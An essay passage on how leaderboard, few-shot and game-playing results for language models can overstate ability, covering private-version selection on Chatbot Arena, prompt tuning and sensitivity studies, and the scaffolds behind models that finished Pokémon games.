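Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, described how some developers used Chatbot Arena before a release. A developer could enter several versions of an unreleased model under made-up names, collect votes on all of them, and publish only the score of the version it preferred. Singh and colleagues sampled about 5,800 battles between January and March 2025 and recorded the models' replies about their identity. They attributed 27 private versions to Meta and ten to Google. Meta's total was 43 when they included the separate leaderboard for models that handle images. They found none from academic laboratories.

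They did not have the scores of these versions, so they could not show that Meta published its best result or how much it gained by choosing. Several of them also worked for Cohere, which had its own models on the leaderboard, and they say they began the study after noticing that one of those models appeared less often than competitors' models. They disclose both facts, and neither weakens the case for publishing all private scores.

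To estimate the gain, they entered private versions. The site's operators did not know that two of these were identical copies of one Cohere model. The copies scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models between them. Given the margins of error, two identical models should differ by about 12 points on average, so a gap of 17 is ordinary noise. This supports their argument, because noise was enough to move a model past four others.

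The other pair were two versions of a larger Cohere model that had both done well on internal tests. They scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models in between. This gap is a little over twice its standard error, so voters probably did like the higher-scoring version more.

Besides letting a developer choose the best version, private testing gives it more real user requests to train on. Singh and colleagues trained a model on varying amounts of Arena data and raised its win rate on ArenaHard, an automated test built to resemble the Arena, from 23.5% to 49.9%. The same data did little to improve its performance on other tasks. In *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*, LMArena objects that ArenaHard uses a fixed set of 500 questions and a language model as judge, so the result does not directly measure gains on the live leaderboard. This is a fair point, but the experiment is still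 decent evidence that developers can fit a model to the kinds of requests Arena users make.

### How large was the advantage?

LMArena also disputed the size of the selection effect. Singh and colleagues had estimated by simulation that testing 20 versions produces a gain of about 50 points, though a summary in the same paper still gives about 100 points from ten. LMArena replied that the simulation depended on an arbitrarily chosen spread and that the real effect was around 11 points after 50 tests with 3,000 votes.

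The simulation and LMArena's estimate imply different spreads between versions. In the formula, the factor mₖ is 1.87 for 20 versions and 2.25 for 50, so the simulation implies a spread of about 27 points and LMArena's estimate implies about five. Voting noise could plausibly produce a spread of five points after a few thousand votes. A spread of 27 is far too large for noise alone at that stage, but is possible if the versions differ in quality.

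In that case, the winner's lead over the average version comes partly from voting noise and partly from real differences in quality. If both are normally distributed, with standard deviations σ and τ respectively, a fraction τ²/(τ² + σ²) of the lead is real on average. If σ is 11 and τ is 25, the best of 20 versions scores about 51 points above the average version, of which about 43 points are real and eight are luck. LMArena is therefore right that a large gain would mostly reflect a better model, if "better" means preferred by Arena voters. It added that helping developers find their best models is good.

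This is a good answer to the charge that the ratings are mostly noise, but a weaker one to the complaint about fairness. Singh and colleagues also ran a simulation in which a weaker family of models overtook a stronger one because only the weaker family's developer could test many versions and choose the best. LMArena says it has published its rules on unreleased models since March 2024, that any developer may enter as many versions as the site has capacity for, and that Cohere itself tested nine in early 2025. Singh and colleagues believe only some developers knew this was allowed. Even a rule open to every developer can mainly benefit the companies that produce the most versions.

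The excess due to luck also shrinks if votes keep coming in after the choice, because the new votes didn't influence which version was chosen. An 11-point excess after 3,000 votes would fall to about seven points after 2,000 more. But the real part of the gain applies only to the version that voters saw, and a developer might release a different one.

### The two Mavericks

Meta released Llama 4 in early April 2025, and one of its models, Maverick, immediately ranked second on the leaderboard. In *Initial impressions of Llama 4*, Willison first attributed the ranking to Maverick, then corrected himself. Meta's announcement had credited the rating of 1417 to "an experimental chat version", which was not the model people could download. Meta had disclosed the difference, but in a phrase that an attentive reader could miss.

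LMArena published more than 2,000 of the experimental model's battles. The Decoder's *Metas Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025) reported that the model's answers were long, heavily formatted and full of emoticons, and took this as a sign that Meta had tuned it for the benchmark. LMArena then tested the downloadable Maverick, which ranked 32nd, below older models such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, according to Tech Edition's *Meta's plain Maverick AI model falls behind in benchmark rankings*.

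A fall of thirty places is probably far too large to be luck in the voting, since Singh and colleagues' identical copies were only four models apart. More likely, these were two different models, one of which Meta had adapted to please voters. The rating of 1417 was decent evidence for a ceiling claim about how much Arena users could like a chat model built on Llama 4, but poor evidence about the model that developers were downloading.

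A Meta spokesperson called the model "a chat optimized version we experimented with" and said that the company tries "all types of custom variants", in a statement quoted in The Verge Today's *Meta llama 4 maverick benchmarks gaming*. LMArena said that Meta's reading of the platform's policy "did not match what we expect from model providers" and that Meta should have made it clearer that the model was customised.

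The experimental Maverick may have been the highest-scoring of the 27 private versions, but Singh and colleagues' data are not enough to confirm this. The abstract of the 2025 NeurIPS version, also titled *The Leaderboard Illusion*, attributes the 27 versions only to "one provider".

### What the Arena changed

Singh and colleagues asked LMArena to publish every private score permanently and to limit each developer to, for example, three private versions at a time. LMArena promised only to say explicitly that all developers may test multiple versions, and to mark a score as provisional until it had 2,000 fresh votes if the developer had tested more than ten versions in parallel.

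The policy that Arena published on April 30, 2026 goes further in some respects. A score now counts as preliminary after any anonymous testing, no matter how few versions the developer tried, though the policy requires only "enough" fresh votes and gives no number. A developer that wants a rating listed shortly before a public release must confirm in writing that the tested and released models are identical, and Arena removes the model if they differ. Once testing of a public model starts, the developer cannot stop it or withhold the score.

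These rules would probably have kept the experimental Maverick's rating from standing for long as a rating of the downloadable model. They do much less to limit selection among unreleased versions. Developers may still test several versions, see the results in private and withdraw any they like. The policy does not require them to disclose how many they tried, so readers would not know the k needed to correct a preliminary score for best-of-k selection.

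## Prompts chosen with more examples than the claim admits: few-shot learning since GPT-3

Only a company with a large computing budget can test 27 versions of a language model, but almost anyone can try 27 prompts on one model in an afternoon. The published result need not reveal that the other prompts were tried. This matters a great deal for claims about few-shot learning, because they are claims about how little a person had to show the model.

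### The claim about GPT-3

Until 2020, researchers usually adapted a language model to a new task by fine-tuning it, or training it further on thousands of labelled examples. This changed its weights, the numbers that determine its output. Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020), in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, skipped this step with GPT-3, an OpenAI model with 175 billion weights. In few-shot prompting, a person writes some worked examples into the prompt and leaves the last one unfinished. The prompt might contain three film reviews, each followed by "Positive" or "Negative", and then a fourth review with no label. The model continues the text without any change to its weights, and its next word counts as its answer. Brown and colleagues typically used 10 to 100 examples, as many as would fit in the prompt. They also tested GPT-3 with one example (one-shot) and with only an instruction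 (zero-shot).

People can usually do a new language task after a brief instruction or a few examples, and GPT-3's results suggested that large models were starting to do the same. On TriviaQA, a set of quiz questions, GPT-3 scored 64.3% with no examples, 68.0% with one and 71.2% in the few-shot test. The few-shot score beat those of fine-tuned models that, like GPT-3, could not look anything up. Brown and colleagues left open whether the model learns a new task from the examples or recognises one from its training data.

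They also disclosed some tuning. Where a benchmark had separate development and test sets, they tried several numbers of examples on the development set and used the best one on the test set. On three multiple-choice benchmarks, they changed how they scored the answers because this improved results on development data.

A test score obtained this way is sound, because nobody tuned on the test questions, but the claimed number of examples is too low. A development set can hold hundreds of labelled examples, and if they helped to choose the set-up, the method used more than the few dozen in the prompt. The office agent's builders, by contrast, were open about which tasks they used, but their score was too high.

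### Choosing a prompt with five examples

In *True Few-Shot Learning with Language Models*, Perez, Kiela and Cho (2021) examined how well few-shot learning works when researchers use only the few examples they claim to use. They call the usual practice of using more "tuned few-shot learning" and found it in several well-known projects. One is CLIP, an OpenAI model that matches images with text. Its developers reported high zero-shot accuracy on the image benchmark ImageNet, but they had tuned the prompts and label names on ImageNet's training set of 1.28 million images. They credited prompt tuning alone with a 5% gain. Perez and colleagues argue that CLIP should be compared with systems trained on those labelled examples, since anyone who has that many could train on them.

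The main experiment used LAMA, a benchmark of 41 kinds of fact, such as where a person was born. Each kind came with an average of about twelve candidate prompts. People wrote some of these by hand ("The birthplace of Dante was"), and software produced others by paraphrasing or by searching Wikipedia. The experiment tested nine models, from 82 million to 175 billion weights, and allowed five examples per kind of fact.

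They chose between prompts in two ways. Cross-validation hides each example in turn, shows the model the others, and measures how much probability it gives to the hidden answer:

CV(a) = −(1/N) Σᵢ log pₐ(yᵢ | xᵢ, all the other examples),

where a is the prompt, N the number of examples, and xᵢ and yᵢ the question and answer of example i. The other method, minimum description length, shows the model only the examples that came earlier:

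MDL(a) = −(1/N) Σᵢ log pₐ(yᵢ | xᵢ, examples 1 to i−1).

Lower values are better on both measures. The team averaged each measure over all 120 orders of the five examples and picked the prompt with the lowest average.

The prompts they picked were 5 to 7 percentage points less accurate than the best prompt, which a researcher with plenty of held-out examples would have found. Selection closed only 20% to 40% of the gap between the average prompt and the best one. For most model sizes, the prompt that cross-validation picked beat the average prompt only about 56% of the time, and there was roughly a 27% chance of losing about 13 points. With the largest GPT-3, cross-validation found the best prompt 21% of the time, against 9% for a random guess. Neither using up to 40 examples nor using more computation consistently helped.

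The gap of 5 to 7 points may be slightly too large. Perez and colleagues measured accuracy on 120 test examples per kind of fact and apparently used the same measurement to pick the best prompt, so luck probably raised that prompt's score a little. The average prompt is also a weak baseline, because software wrote many of the candidates, and a sensible person's first attempt might do better. But people usually learn what makes a good prompt by trying prompts on labelled examples, so that first attempt would probably depend on labelled examples too.

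Perez and colleagues repeated the exercise with ADAPET, then the leading few-shot method on the language benchmark SuperGLUE. ADAPET fine-tunes a model on 32 examples, but its developers had chosen its settings using validation data. With the best settings, it averaged 77.2. With settings chosen from the 32 examples alone, it averaged 73.0 or 73.4, depending on the selection method, slightly worse than with settings chosen at random (73.9). Those scores also put ADAPET below PET and iPET, two earlier methods it had appeared to improve on. This comparison is a bit unfair to ADAPET, since Perez and colleagues doubt that PET and iPET were developed without any validation data.

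### The order and format of the examples

The choice of prompt mattered with GPT-3 and its immediate successors because reasonable prompts did not all work equally well. In *Calibrate Before Use*, Zhao, Wallace and colleagues (2021) gave a smaller GPT-3 model four labelled film reviews and asked it to classify others. Changing only the order of the four examples could move its accuracy from 54.3%, close to chance, to 93.4%.

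Zhao and colleagues traced much of this to simple biases. The model favoured labels that were common in the prompt or appeared near its end. After three positive examples and a final negative one, it answered "Negative" almost 90% of the time. It also favoured words that were common in its training data. To correct for these biases, the researchers replaced the review with a meaningless input such as "N/A" and recorded the probability of each label. In one case the model gave "Positive" a probability of 61.8%, when a neutral model would have given 50%. They then divided each label's probability on a real review by its probability on the meaningless input, which removed most of the bias and raised average accuracy by up to 30 points. The correction needs no extra labelled data, so it is compatible with a few-shot claim. However, the researchers disclose that they chose their set of meaningless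 inputs based on results on one news benchmark, then reused it unchanged on the others.

Sclar, Choi and colleagues (2023), in *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*, varied the formatting of prompts, such as capital letters, spacing and the punctuation after a label like "Passage", while keeping the wording and examples the same. On one task, the accuracy of Meta's LLaMA-2-13B differed by 76 points between two formats. That often-quoted figure is the extreme. Across 53 tasks, the median difference between the best and worst of ten random formats was 7.5 points, so a researcher who picked the best of ten would typically have gained a little under four points over the average format.

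A gain of that size can still change how models rank. When one of two LLaMA-2 models led by at least two points under one prompt format, there was a 14% chance that the other led by at least two points under a different format. Sclar and colleagues therefore recommend reporting the range of scores across plausible formats.

### How much of this came from the scoring

Zhao and colleagues also found that, with one prompt, the model called too many reviews positive, but it would have been right 94% of the time if "Positive" had required a probability of 68% instead of 50%. The model could tell good reviews from bad ones, but the 50% threshold was wrong for that prompt.

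Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Flaw or Artifact?* that prompt sensitivity in general comes largely from how answers are scored. Researchers often score multiple-choice questions by comparing the probabilities a model gives to the listed options, or by searching its reply for an exact string. A correct answer in an unexpected form then counts as wrong. Hua and colleagues tested seven models on six benchmarks with twelve prompt templates each, and had a second language model judge whether each answer meant the same as the correct one. On the science benchmark ARC-Challenge, the accuracy of Google's Gemma-2 ranged from 25% to 90% across templates under the old scoring, with a standard deviation of 28 points. With a model as judge, the standard deviation fell to half a point. Rankings of four open models also became much more stable, as the average correlation between templates rose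 from 0.30 to 0.92. On a mathematics benchmark with a carefully written scoring program, accuracy had varied little between templates even under the old scoring.

This is a strong reply to the older figures, including those of Sclar and colleagues, who mostly scored by comparing probabilities, but it doesn't remove the problem entirely. When people graded a sample of the answers, the verdict was the same across all twelve templates on 73% of questions, and on only 52% of a set of very hard science questions. Hua and colleagues consider these figures high, but the 73% also means that about a quarter of the questions were answered correctly with some templates and incorrectly with others. The averages held steady because gains and losses cancelled out, but a developer who chooses a prompt on fifty tasks can still keep the gains.

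The judge also needs a prompt. Hua and colleagues got nearly the same scores from two judge models, which is reassuring. But *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) tested six features of a judge's instructions, including length and choice of verb, and none did better than chance at predicting how well judge models agreed with each other, so there is apparently no simple rule for writing a reliable judge prompt.

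### Whether current models are still sensitive

In October 2026, *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* still called prompt sensitivity "a well-documented phenomenon", but the largest differences it cites come from LLaMA-2 models. Stronger models are much less sensitive, at least on short questions with a definite answer.

*AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score* (Ku, 2026) tested eight reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, on 1,037 questions from the American law-school admission test. Ku used three prompts: the bare question, a detailed prompt with an expert persona and a prescribed method, and a prompt that allowed only a single letter in reply. GPT-5 scored between 98.6% and 98.8% under all three, and Claude Opus 4 between 97.8% and 98.0%. Scores this high leave little room for a better prompt to help. But the choice of prompt also had no significant effect on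 two small models that scored around 60%, although their results were too noisy to rule out a difference of two points.

A short test can easily mislead. On a single exam of 77 questions, one of those small models scored 53.2%, 59.7% and 70.1% under the three prompts, a statistically significant difference. A researcher with only that exam could have published a 17-point gain from prompting. On the 1,037 questions, however, the model scored 63.2%, 61.7% and 62.7% with the same prompts.

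The perfect score in Ku's title is also partly due to selection. His five strongest models each took the 77-question exam under three prompts. A model that answers 98% of questions correctly has about a one in five chance of getting all 77 right, so fifteen attempts at that accuracy should produce about three perfect scores, which is how many there were. Ku reports all the attempts, so readers can check this.

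Other results from 2026 also suggest that sensitivity falls as models improve. *CombEval* (2026) required models to answer two logically equivalent versions of the same counting problem. GPT-5.5's accuracy was only 0.76% lower than with a single version, while GPT-5.1, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Gemini 3 Flash lost more.

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) sets a harder standard. Its questions are easy for people and come in families of four close variants. The five best of 18 models answered 96% to 98% of questions correctly on a single try, but on average they got all four variants right on all four tries for only 85.8% of families. If a model with 97% accuracy failed at random, it would give sixteen correct answers in a row only about 61% of the time, so the failures cluster on particular questions, most of which involve reading an image. The variants also changed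 names and pictures, and Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that some model had already failed, which weakens the evidence about wording.

Small models are still sensitive to how a prompt is arranged. Karmakar and Chatterjee (2026), in *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses*, tested five models with three to eight billion weights. Moving the instruction away from the text it applied to lowered every model's accuracy by 6 to 47 points on classifying film reviews and news stories, but had no consistent effect on two reasoning benchmarks. Asking the models to reason step by step seemed to cut their accuracy on ARC-Challenge from 71–90% to 10–20%, but Karmakar and Chatterjee found that their own scoring program was looking for the answer letter in the wrong place. A better program recovered most of the loss.

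So choosing a prompt carefully probably no longer helps a strong model much on factual questions. That is much less clear for questions with no right answer.

### 2,430 ways to test for anchoring

Vaccaro demonstrated this with anchoring, the tendency of people to give estimates close to a number they have just seen. Someone who is first asked whether a river is longer than 5,000 kilometres will usually guess a greater length than someone asked about 500. The standard measure is

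anchoring index = (median estimate after high anchor − median estimate after low anchor) / (high anchor − low anchor).

An index of 0 means the anchor had no effect, and 1 means estimates moved as far as the anchor did. People typically score between 0.3 and 0.6.

Vaccaro tested nine models from the Gemini, OpenAI and Llama families. She combined each with three system prompts (a human-like persona, an incentive, or none), three distances between the anchor and the true value, three ways of presenting the anchor, five questions, and two rules on whether to drop outliers. This gives 9 × 3 × 3 × 3 × 5 × 2 = 2,430 designs, any of which a researcher could defend. The anchoring index ranged from below zero, meaning estimates moved away from the anchor, to above 1. Depending on the design, a researcher could therefore have reported human-like anchoring, no anchoring or reverse anchoring.

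The range shows what a researcher could have found by searching, but not how often an honest researcher would be wrong. Noise alone would put the lowest and highest of 2,430 results far apart. Some of the differences are probably also real, since models may well respond differently to a remote anchor and a near one. Vaccaro calls the simulation illustrative and takes no position on whether language models anchor.

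Vaccaro points out that a researcher can also choose which models to report in a robustness check, such as a statement that the effect appeared in three models from different families. There are 84 ways to choose three models out of nine, and 270 combinations of the other choices, so her simulation contains 22,680 possible three-model reports. Suppose each model has a 20% chance of showing anchoring by accident, independently of the others. Three models named in advance will all show it 0.8% of the time, but at least three of the nine will show it 26% of the time, and the researcher can then report three that do. Models trained on similar data tend to make similar mistakes, so the true figures would differ, but three successes out of nine are always much weaker evidence than three out of three.

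Vaccaro thinks experiments on AI agents are unusually prone to this, because they involve as many choices as a psychology study and are as easy to rerun as an ordinary benchmark.

Horton and colleagues, who use language models to simulate economic behaviour, draw nearly the opposite conclusion. They see little benefit in committing to a plan in advance when an experiment costs a dollar and takes thirty seconds. They have a point, because the low cost also helps sceptics test the alternatives, as Vaccaro did in her own simulation. She answers that reviewers rarely have time to do this. Published code lets others repeat the final design, but it doesn't include the designs that the researcher tried and dropped.

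### What has to be held out

Researchers can legitimately try as many prompts as they like, provided that they count the examples they use and then test on different ones. If someone compares twelve prompts on 200 labelled examples and adds five more examples to the best prompt, the method used 205 examples by the rule of Perez and colleagues, and the natural comparison is a model fine-tuned on 205. They also ask researchers to list every prompt they considered, explain how they chose, and run the test set only once if possible. Researchers should not borrow settings that someone else tuned on the same benchmark, because the examples used for that tuning would go uncounted.

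A researcher who wants to claim that five examples of a task are enough can develop the prompt on other tasks and use it unchanged on the new one, much as DeepMind chose DQN's settings on five games and kept them for the rest. Perez and colleagues treat this as a separate category because it uses data from other tasks, but it does support a claim that the model handled the new task without further human adaptation.

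The final test questions have to be new even when the choice is only between prompt formats. *A Benchmark on LLM-Based Power Flow Computation* (2026) tested models on calculations about electricity networks. The format that worked best for Gemini 2.5 Pro on 50 cases gave an average error of 0.70 on 100 new ones, while another format gave 0.40. The new questions should also include cases that the old prompt got right, since fixing one mistake can cause others. Simpson, Kozak and Doake (2026), in *Confidently Wrong*, found that Claude Opus 4.6 wrongly rejected seven of 68 cases under a set of invented spacecraft rules. A prompt they wrote to fix this cut the wrongful rejections to four but added 20 wrongful approvals, so accuracy fell from 90% to 65%. Their company sells a rule-based alternative to language models, so they had little reason to look for a better prompt.

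The scoring program needs the same treatment as the prompt. A researcher who repairs it after seeing the test results, as Karmakar and Chatterjee had to, should publish the scores from before and after the repair. In experiments like the one on anchoring, where there are no correct answers to withhold, the researcher can develop the design on two of the questions and a few of the models, then run it once on the rest and report every result. On Vaccaro's proposed preregistration form, researchers would also state how many prompts and models they tried beforehand.

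The record should also include the test date, because a model's score can change while its name stays the same. Simpson and colleagues ran the same prompt on GPT-5.4 in March and April 2026, and the model's score on a set of insurance cases rose from 96.6% to 100%.

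## Language models that finished Pokémon games

Rewording a prompt now does little to improve a strong model's answers to factual questions, but on a task that takes days and many thousands of actions, the rest of the scaffold can determine whether the model makes any progress. Pokémon, a series of role-playing games that began in 1996, is a well-documented example. The player explores a map, trains creatures and fights eight gym leaders, each of whom gives a badge. The player then goes through Victory Road, a cave of boulder puzzles, and fights four elite trainers and a champion.

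In February 2025, Anthropic began streaming its Claude model's attempts at Pokémon Red. The stream, Claude Plays Pokémon, inspired an independent software engineer, Joel Zhang, to try the same with Google's Gemini, according to TechRadar's *Google's Gemini AI Is now a Pokémon Master*. His project, Gemini Plays Pokémon, finished the nearly identical Pokémon Blue that May with a great deal of help from its scaffold. By mid-2026, newer models had finished a Pokémon game with very little scaffold help.

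### What a model needs in order to play

To play a Pokémon game, a language model needs at least a program that sends it a picture of the screen, turns its reply into button presses, and repeats. That was not enough for the models of early 2025. *Research Notes*, an anonymous 2025 account, describes running Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Gemini 2.5 Pro and OpenAI's o3 on Pokémon Red in nearly the same scaffold. In the opening bedroom, the models usually mistook the bed or a plant for the staircase, and typically wandered for 50 to 70 actions before stumbling on the real one.

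The author started from Anthropic's public code and added an aid for each of the models' weaknesses. A coloured overlay marked blocked squares red and open squares cyan. A line of text named the current town, because without it the models made up a location. Regular summaries served as long-term memory, and a second copy of the model gave advice when the first got stuck. Much of the prompt, like the office agent's, came from watching failures. For instance, the author told the models that doors are at the bottom of buildings, and found that recommending a "depth-first search" helped Claude in a forest maze.

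Claude's scaffold on the public stream had a similar overlay, a critic, and a tool that walked the character to any on-screen square Claude chose. Zhang described Gemini's scaffold on his information page, *Gemini Plays Pokemon* (2025). Gemini received a screenshot with a grid drawn over it, data from the game's memory such as the player's position, and a text map that filled in as it explored. It could also call on two copies of itself with specialised prompts. The Pathfinder planned routes through complicated areas, and the Boulder Puzzle Strategist worked on the puzzles in Victory Road. Another copy, Guidance Gemini, criticised the play every 25 turns and suggested what to do next.

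*Gemini 2.5* (2025), Google's technical report on the model, adds that the boulder prompt explained the puzzle's physics. The main prompt also included "a small number of general tips for gameplay", in a passage that *A Language for Describing Agentic LLM Contexts* (2026) reproduces.

*DeepMind Shows Us the Messy Reality of Agent Building* (2025) notes that Gemini played "roughly as well" without seeing the screen, so the text that Zhang's code supplied was enough. The run is therefore poor evidence that the model could play from the screen, though it may still be good evidence about its planning.

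### A scaffold that changed during the run

Zhang kept changing the scaffold while Gemini played. In mid-April he added the Pathfinder, which got Gemini through a maze it had been unable to solve. He also added the Boulder Puzzle Strategist for Victory Road, although Gemini could occasionally solve those puzzles without it.

Zhang was open about changing the framework during the run. Bradshaw's *Is Gemini now better than Claude at Pokémon?* (2025) quotes a statement he posted at the time, that the framework "continues to evolve" and that his changes improved Gemini's decision-making in general. He supplied no walkthrough and later listed one specific hint, to talk to a certain enemy twice to get a key, which was needed because of a bug in the game. He also asked people not to treat the project as a benchmark. His distinction between general improvements and hints is reasonable, but it is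 hard to apply to a helper built for one kind of puzzle in one cave. The helper's prompt contained no solutions, but Zhang had identified the obstacle and decided what kind of reasoning it required.

When Gemini won, Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, credited only the model, writing, "What a finish! Gemini 2.5 Pro just completed Pokémon Blue!" BusinessGhana's *Gemini has beaten Pokémon Blue* quotes this alongside an earlier post by Logan Kilpatrick, a Google product lead, who compared Gemini's five badges with the next best model's three, "though with a different agent harness". The Decoder's *Google's reasoning LLM Gemini 2.5 Pro beats Pokémon Blue* mentioned "significant technical support". Anyone who followed the coverage could therefore have learned about the human adaptation.

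Zhang then wiped Gemini's memory and started the game again. He promised not to intervene unless a limitation of the system left Gemini completely stuck, in which case he would fix the problem and restart. *The PokeAgent Challenge* (Karten, Grigsby and colleagues, 2026) reports that Gemini completed Blue in 406 hours. That must be the second attempt, because the first had passed 440 hours in April without finishing the game. The second run is much better evidence of autonomy, since nobody was repairing the scaffold while Gemini played. But Zhang had developed that scaffold on the same game, so the run is weak evidence of how Gemini would have done on a new one.

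### Replacing the person who rewrote the scaffold

Zhang later co-wrote the fullest account of the project. *Continual Harness* (Karten, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) states that "a human reads trajectories [records of play] and rewrites the harness".

They also describe two later games, Crystal and Yellow Legacy, a fan-made version of Pokémon Yellow. For both, Zhang replaced the hand-written helpers with general tools that let Gemini write its own. Gemini finished both games in 2025. In Yellow Legacy's final battles, it needed 18 to 20 attempts against each of the four elite trainers, and it revised its battle instructions along the way. It once wrote a program to steer a travel menu, called it in the wrong format 842 times, and spent 1,003 turns in the menu looking for a destination that wasn't there. A person still repaired recurring failures between runs.

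The Continual Harness method gives that job to the model. It treats the scaffold as four editable parts,

H = (p, G, K, M),

where p is the system prompt, G the helper agents, K the skills (advice or code that the model can reuse) and M the memory. The agent begins with a generic prompt, basic controls and tools for editing its scaffold, but no helpers, learned skills or memories. At each step it receives a screenshot and a text map and chooses which buttons to press.

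After a warm-up period, a second role for the same model, the Refiner, reviews the play at fixed intervals. It reads the most recent stretch and looks for signs of failure, such as walking in circles, failed tool calls, stalled objectives and unexplored areas. It then makes four passes over the scaffold:

1. It rewrites the prompt to address the failures.
2. It creates helpers for routines that keep recurring, corrects existing helpers and deletes unproductive ones.
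3. It turns successful sequences of actions into skills and repairs code that crashed.
4. It adds missing facts to memory, updates old ones and lowers the priority of places the agent has left behind.

These edits, Δ = (Δp, ΔG, ΔK, ΔM), replace the prompt and add, change or delete entries in the other parts of the scaffold H. The agent then continues from the same point in the game with the new scaffold, H ⊕ Δ. Many automatic methods for improving prompts restart the task after every revision, which makes it hard to learn from problems that only appear late in a long game.

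People still chose the four parts and the kinds of failure to look for, drawing on what they had seen in Zhang's runs. They tested the method on Red, which is almost the same game as Blue, and on Emerald, a 2004 game that is a fairer test because its map and mechanics are different.

### Minimal, self-refined and expert scaffolds

On Emerald, the team measured progress by 31 milestones, ending at the third gym, and gave each run 24 hours. With Gemini 3 Pro in a minimal scaffold, which had no helpers, skills or memory, the median run reached 98% of the milestones and cost $215 in model fees. With self-refinement from scratch, the median run reached 100% and cost $130. The difference in progress is less than one milestone, but the cost was about 40% lower.

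The weaker models gained less. Gemini 3 Flash reached 77% for $30 in the minimal scaffold. Its best self-refining variant, which started with the scaffold from an earlier successful run, reached 80% for $42. Flash-Lite, the weakest model, reached 20% in the minimal scaffold and only 3% to 13% with refinement, at a similar or higher cost. The team used as few as three runs per condition, so Flash's small gain is weak evidence that refinement helped. Flash-Lite's result is more convincing because every self-refining variant did worse. Karten, Zhang and colleagues conclude that a model below a certain level of ability can't make good use of the scaffold it builds.

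They also compared the method, by number of button presses, with an expert scaffold that people had built by hand. That scaffold included a route-finding algorithm, a damage calculator, a table of which creatures beat which, and a list of objectives. Self-refinement closed most of the gap between the minimal and expert scaffolds on both games. Navigation improved the most. Early routes were nearly 50% longer than the shortest path, but the excess soon fell below 10%. Most of the remaining gap was inside gyms, where conversations and battles matter more than finding the way. So by 2026 a strong model could do much of the work Zhang had done, at least for navigation.

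It is less clear that a refined scaffold carries over to a new run. The researchers loaded the scaffold from a successful run, so they were selecting on results, and they give conflicting accounts of the Red runs. According to the main text, the agent that inherited a scaffold and kept refining it beat the one that started from scratch at every milestone, but according to the appendix, it fell behind even the agent with the minimal scaffold after it stopped using its inherited helpers.

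Even the minimal scaffold included a text map, which code builds from the game's memory. The map labels walls, open squares, people and objects, and extends slightly beyond the edge of the screen. Karten, Zhang and colleagues included it because models have trouble judging positions from pictures. Gemini 3 Pro's 98% result was therefore obtained with a solution to one of the model's main weaknesses already in place.

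### Testing the model and the scaffold separately

Earlier Pokémon demonstrations changed the model and the scaffold together. In the PokeAgent benchmark, Karten, Grigsby and colleagues vary them separately, comparing different models in one scaffold and different scaffolds around the same models. They describe each system by its tools, memory, feedback, any fine-tuning, and how it presents the game.

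The task was to reach and beat the first gym leader in Pokémon Emerald, with the game running in real time while the model thought. In the team's own scaffold, Gemini 3 Flash took about 2 hours 24 minutes on average, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 took between 6 hours 25 minutes and 20 hours 45 minutes. An average human player needed 1 hour 22 minutes. The same models did much worse in general-purpose coding scaffolds, such as Anthropic's Claude Code, where they lost track of where they were in the game. With no scaffold, models completed effectively 0% of the task.

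A useful scaffold made progress possible for these models, but the Pokémon results also depended on the model. In Zhang's runs of Crystal, Gemini 3 Pro reached comparable early milestones in about half as many turns as Gemini 2.5 Pro with the same scaffold.

The 0% for models without a scaffold seems inconsistent with Gemini 3 Pro's 98% in the minimal scaffold. The text map probably explains part of the difference. The Continual Harness experiments also advanced the game by a fixed amount after each action, so the agent lost no game time by thinking slowly.

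### FireRed from screenshots

In June 2026, Anthropic announced that Claude Fable 5 had beaten FireRed, the 2004 remake of Red, with a "minimal, vision-only harness". According to the caption to Anthropic's video, the model played from raw screenshots, with "no maps, navigation aids, or extra game-state information". Anthropic says that earlier Claude models struggled even with additional tools, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet had needed an overlay, according to Engadget's *Anthropic's Fable AI brings the capabilities of its unreleased Mythos model*. The following month, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reported that GPT-5.6 Sol had also beaten FireRed with a "vision-only harness", on a public stream called GPT_Plays_Pokemon.

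These descriptions cover what the models could see, but not how much people adjusted the prompt beforehand or how many attempts they made. Hu (2026), in *I replicated the vision-only Pokémon run Anthropic showcased*, notes that Anthropic published no code, step count or cost. Hu built a scaffold of about 800 lines that gave Fable 5 only a screenshot, its own notes and summaries, and a tool for pressing buttons. In a single run on a Chinese translation of FireRed, Fable 5 won the first badge after 1,785 decisions, and the run cost $65.40. This supports Anthropic's claim about the scaffold, though only for the first of eight badges.

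Even Hu's prompt of about 350 words reflected earlier failures. Hu added a rule that the model should treat its notes as guesses after a small model recorded that all movement failed and then relied on that note for more than 1,800 turns. In *Further Optimizing the Vision-Only Harness*, Hu found that he was still making design decisions for the model through another rule about notes. A minimal scaffold can therefore contain a fair amount of human adaptation, although these rules concerned how to play from screenshots and would help in many other games.

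Hu also found that Fable 5 already knew FireRed. Despite a prompt not to rely on memory, its notes mentioned "Oak's Parcel", an item the player has to deliver, 141 turns before the item appeared in the game. In Crystal, with the same scaffold, the model failed to cross the first route in 763 turns over three starts. Hu thinks this is because it remembers Crystal in less detail, which is plausible, but a single difficult passage could also explain the failure. In Chollet's terms, FireRed was not a new situation for the system, so the result is weak evidence about unfamiliar games. But memory can't explain most of the progress since 2025, because the models in *Research Notes* also knew the plot of Red and still couldn't find the stairs.

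Pichai's sentence was misleading in May 2025 as a claim that Gemini 2.5 Pro had finished the game unaided. About a year later, similar sentences about Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol were largely accurate, at least for a game the models knew well. By spring 2026, Gemini's own project had also finished Blue without the text map, the Pathfinder or the boulder helper, although the model could still write its own navigation scripts. The later wins don't make the first one better evidence of what Gemini 2.5 Pro could do alone, but they show that within about a year some language models no longer needed as much help as Zhang's scaffold had provided.

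## ARC-AGI-3 and the dispute over what may surround the model

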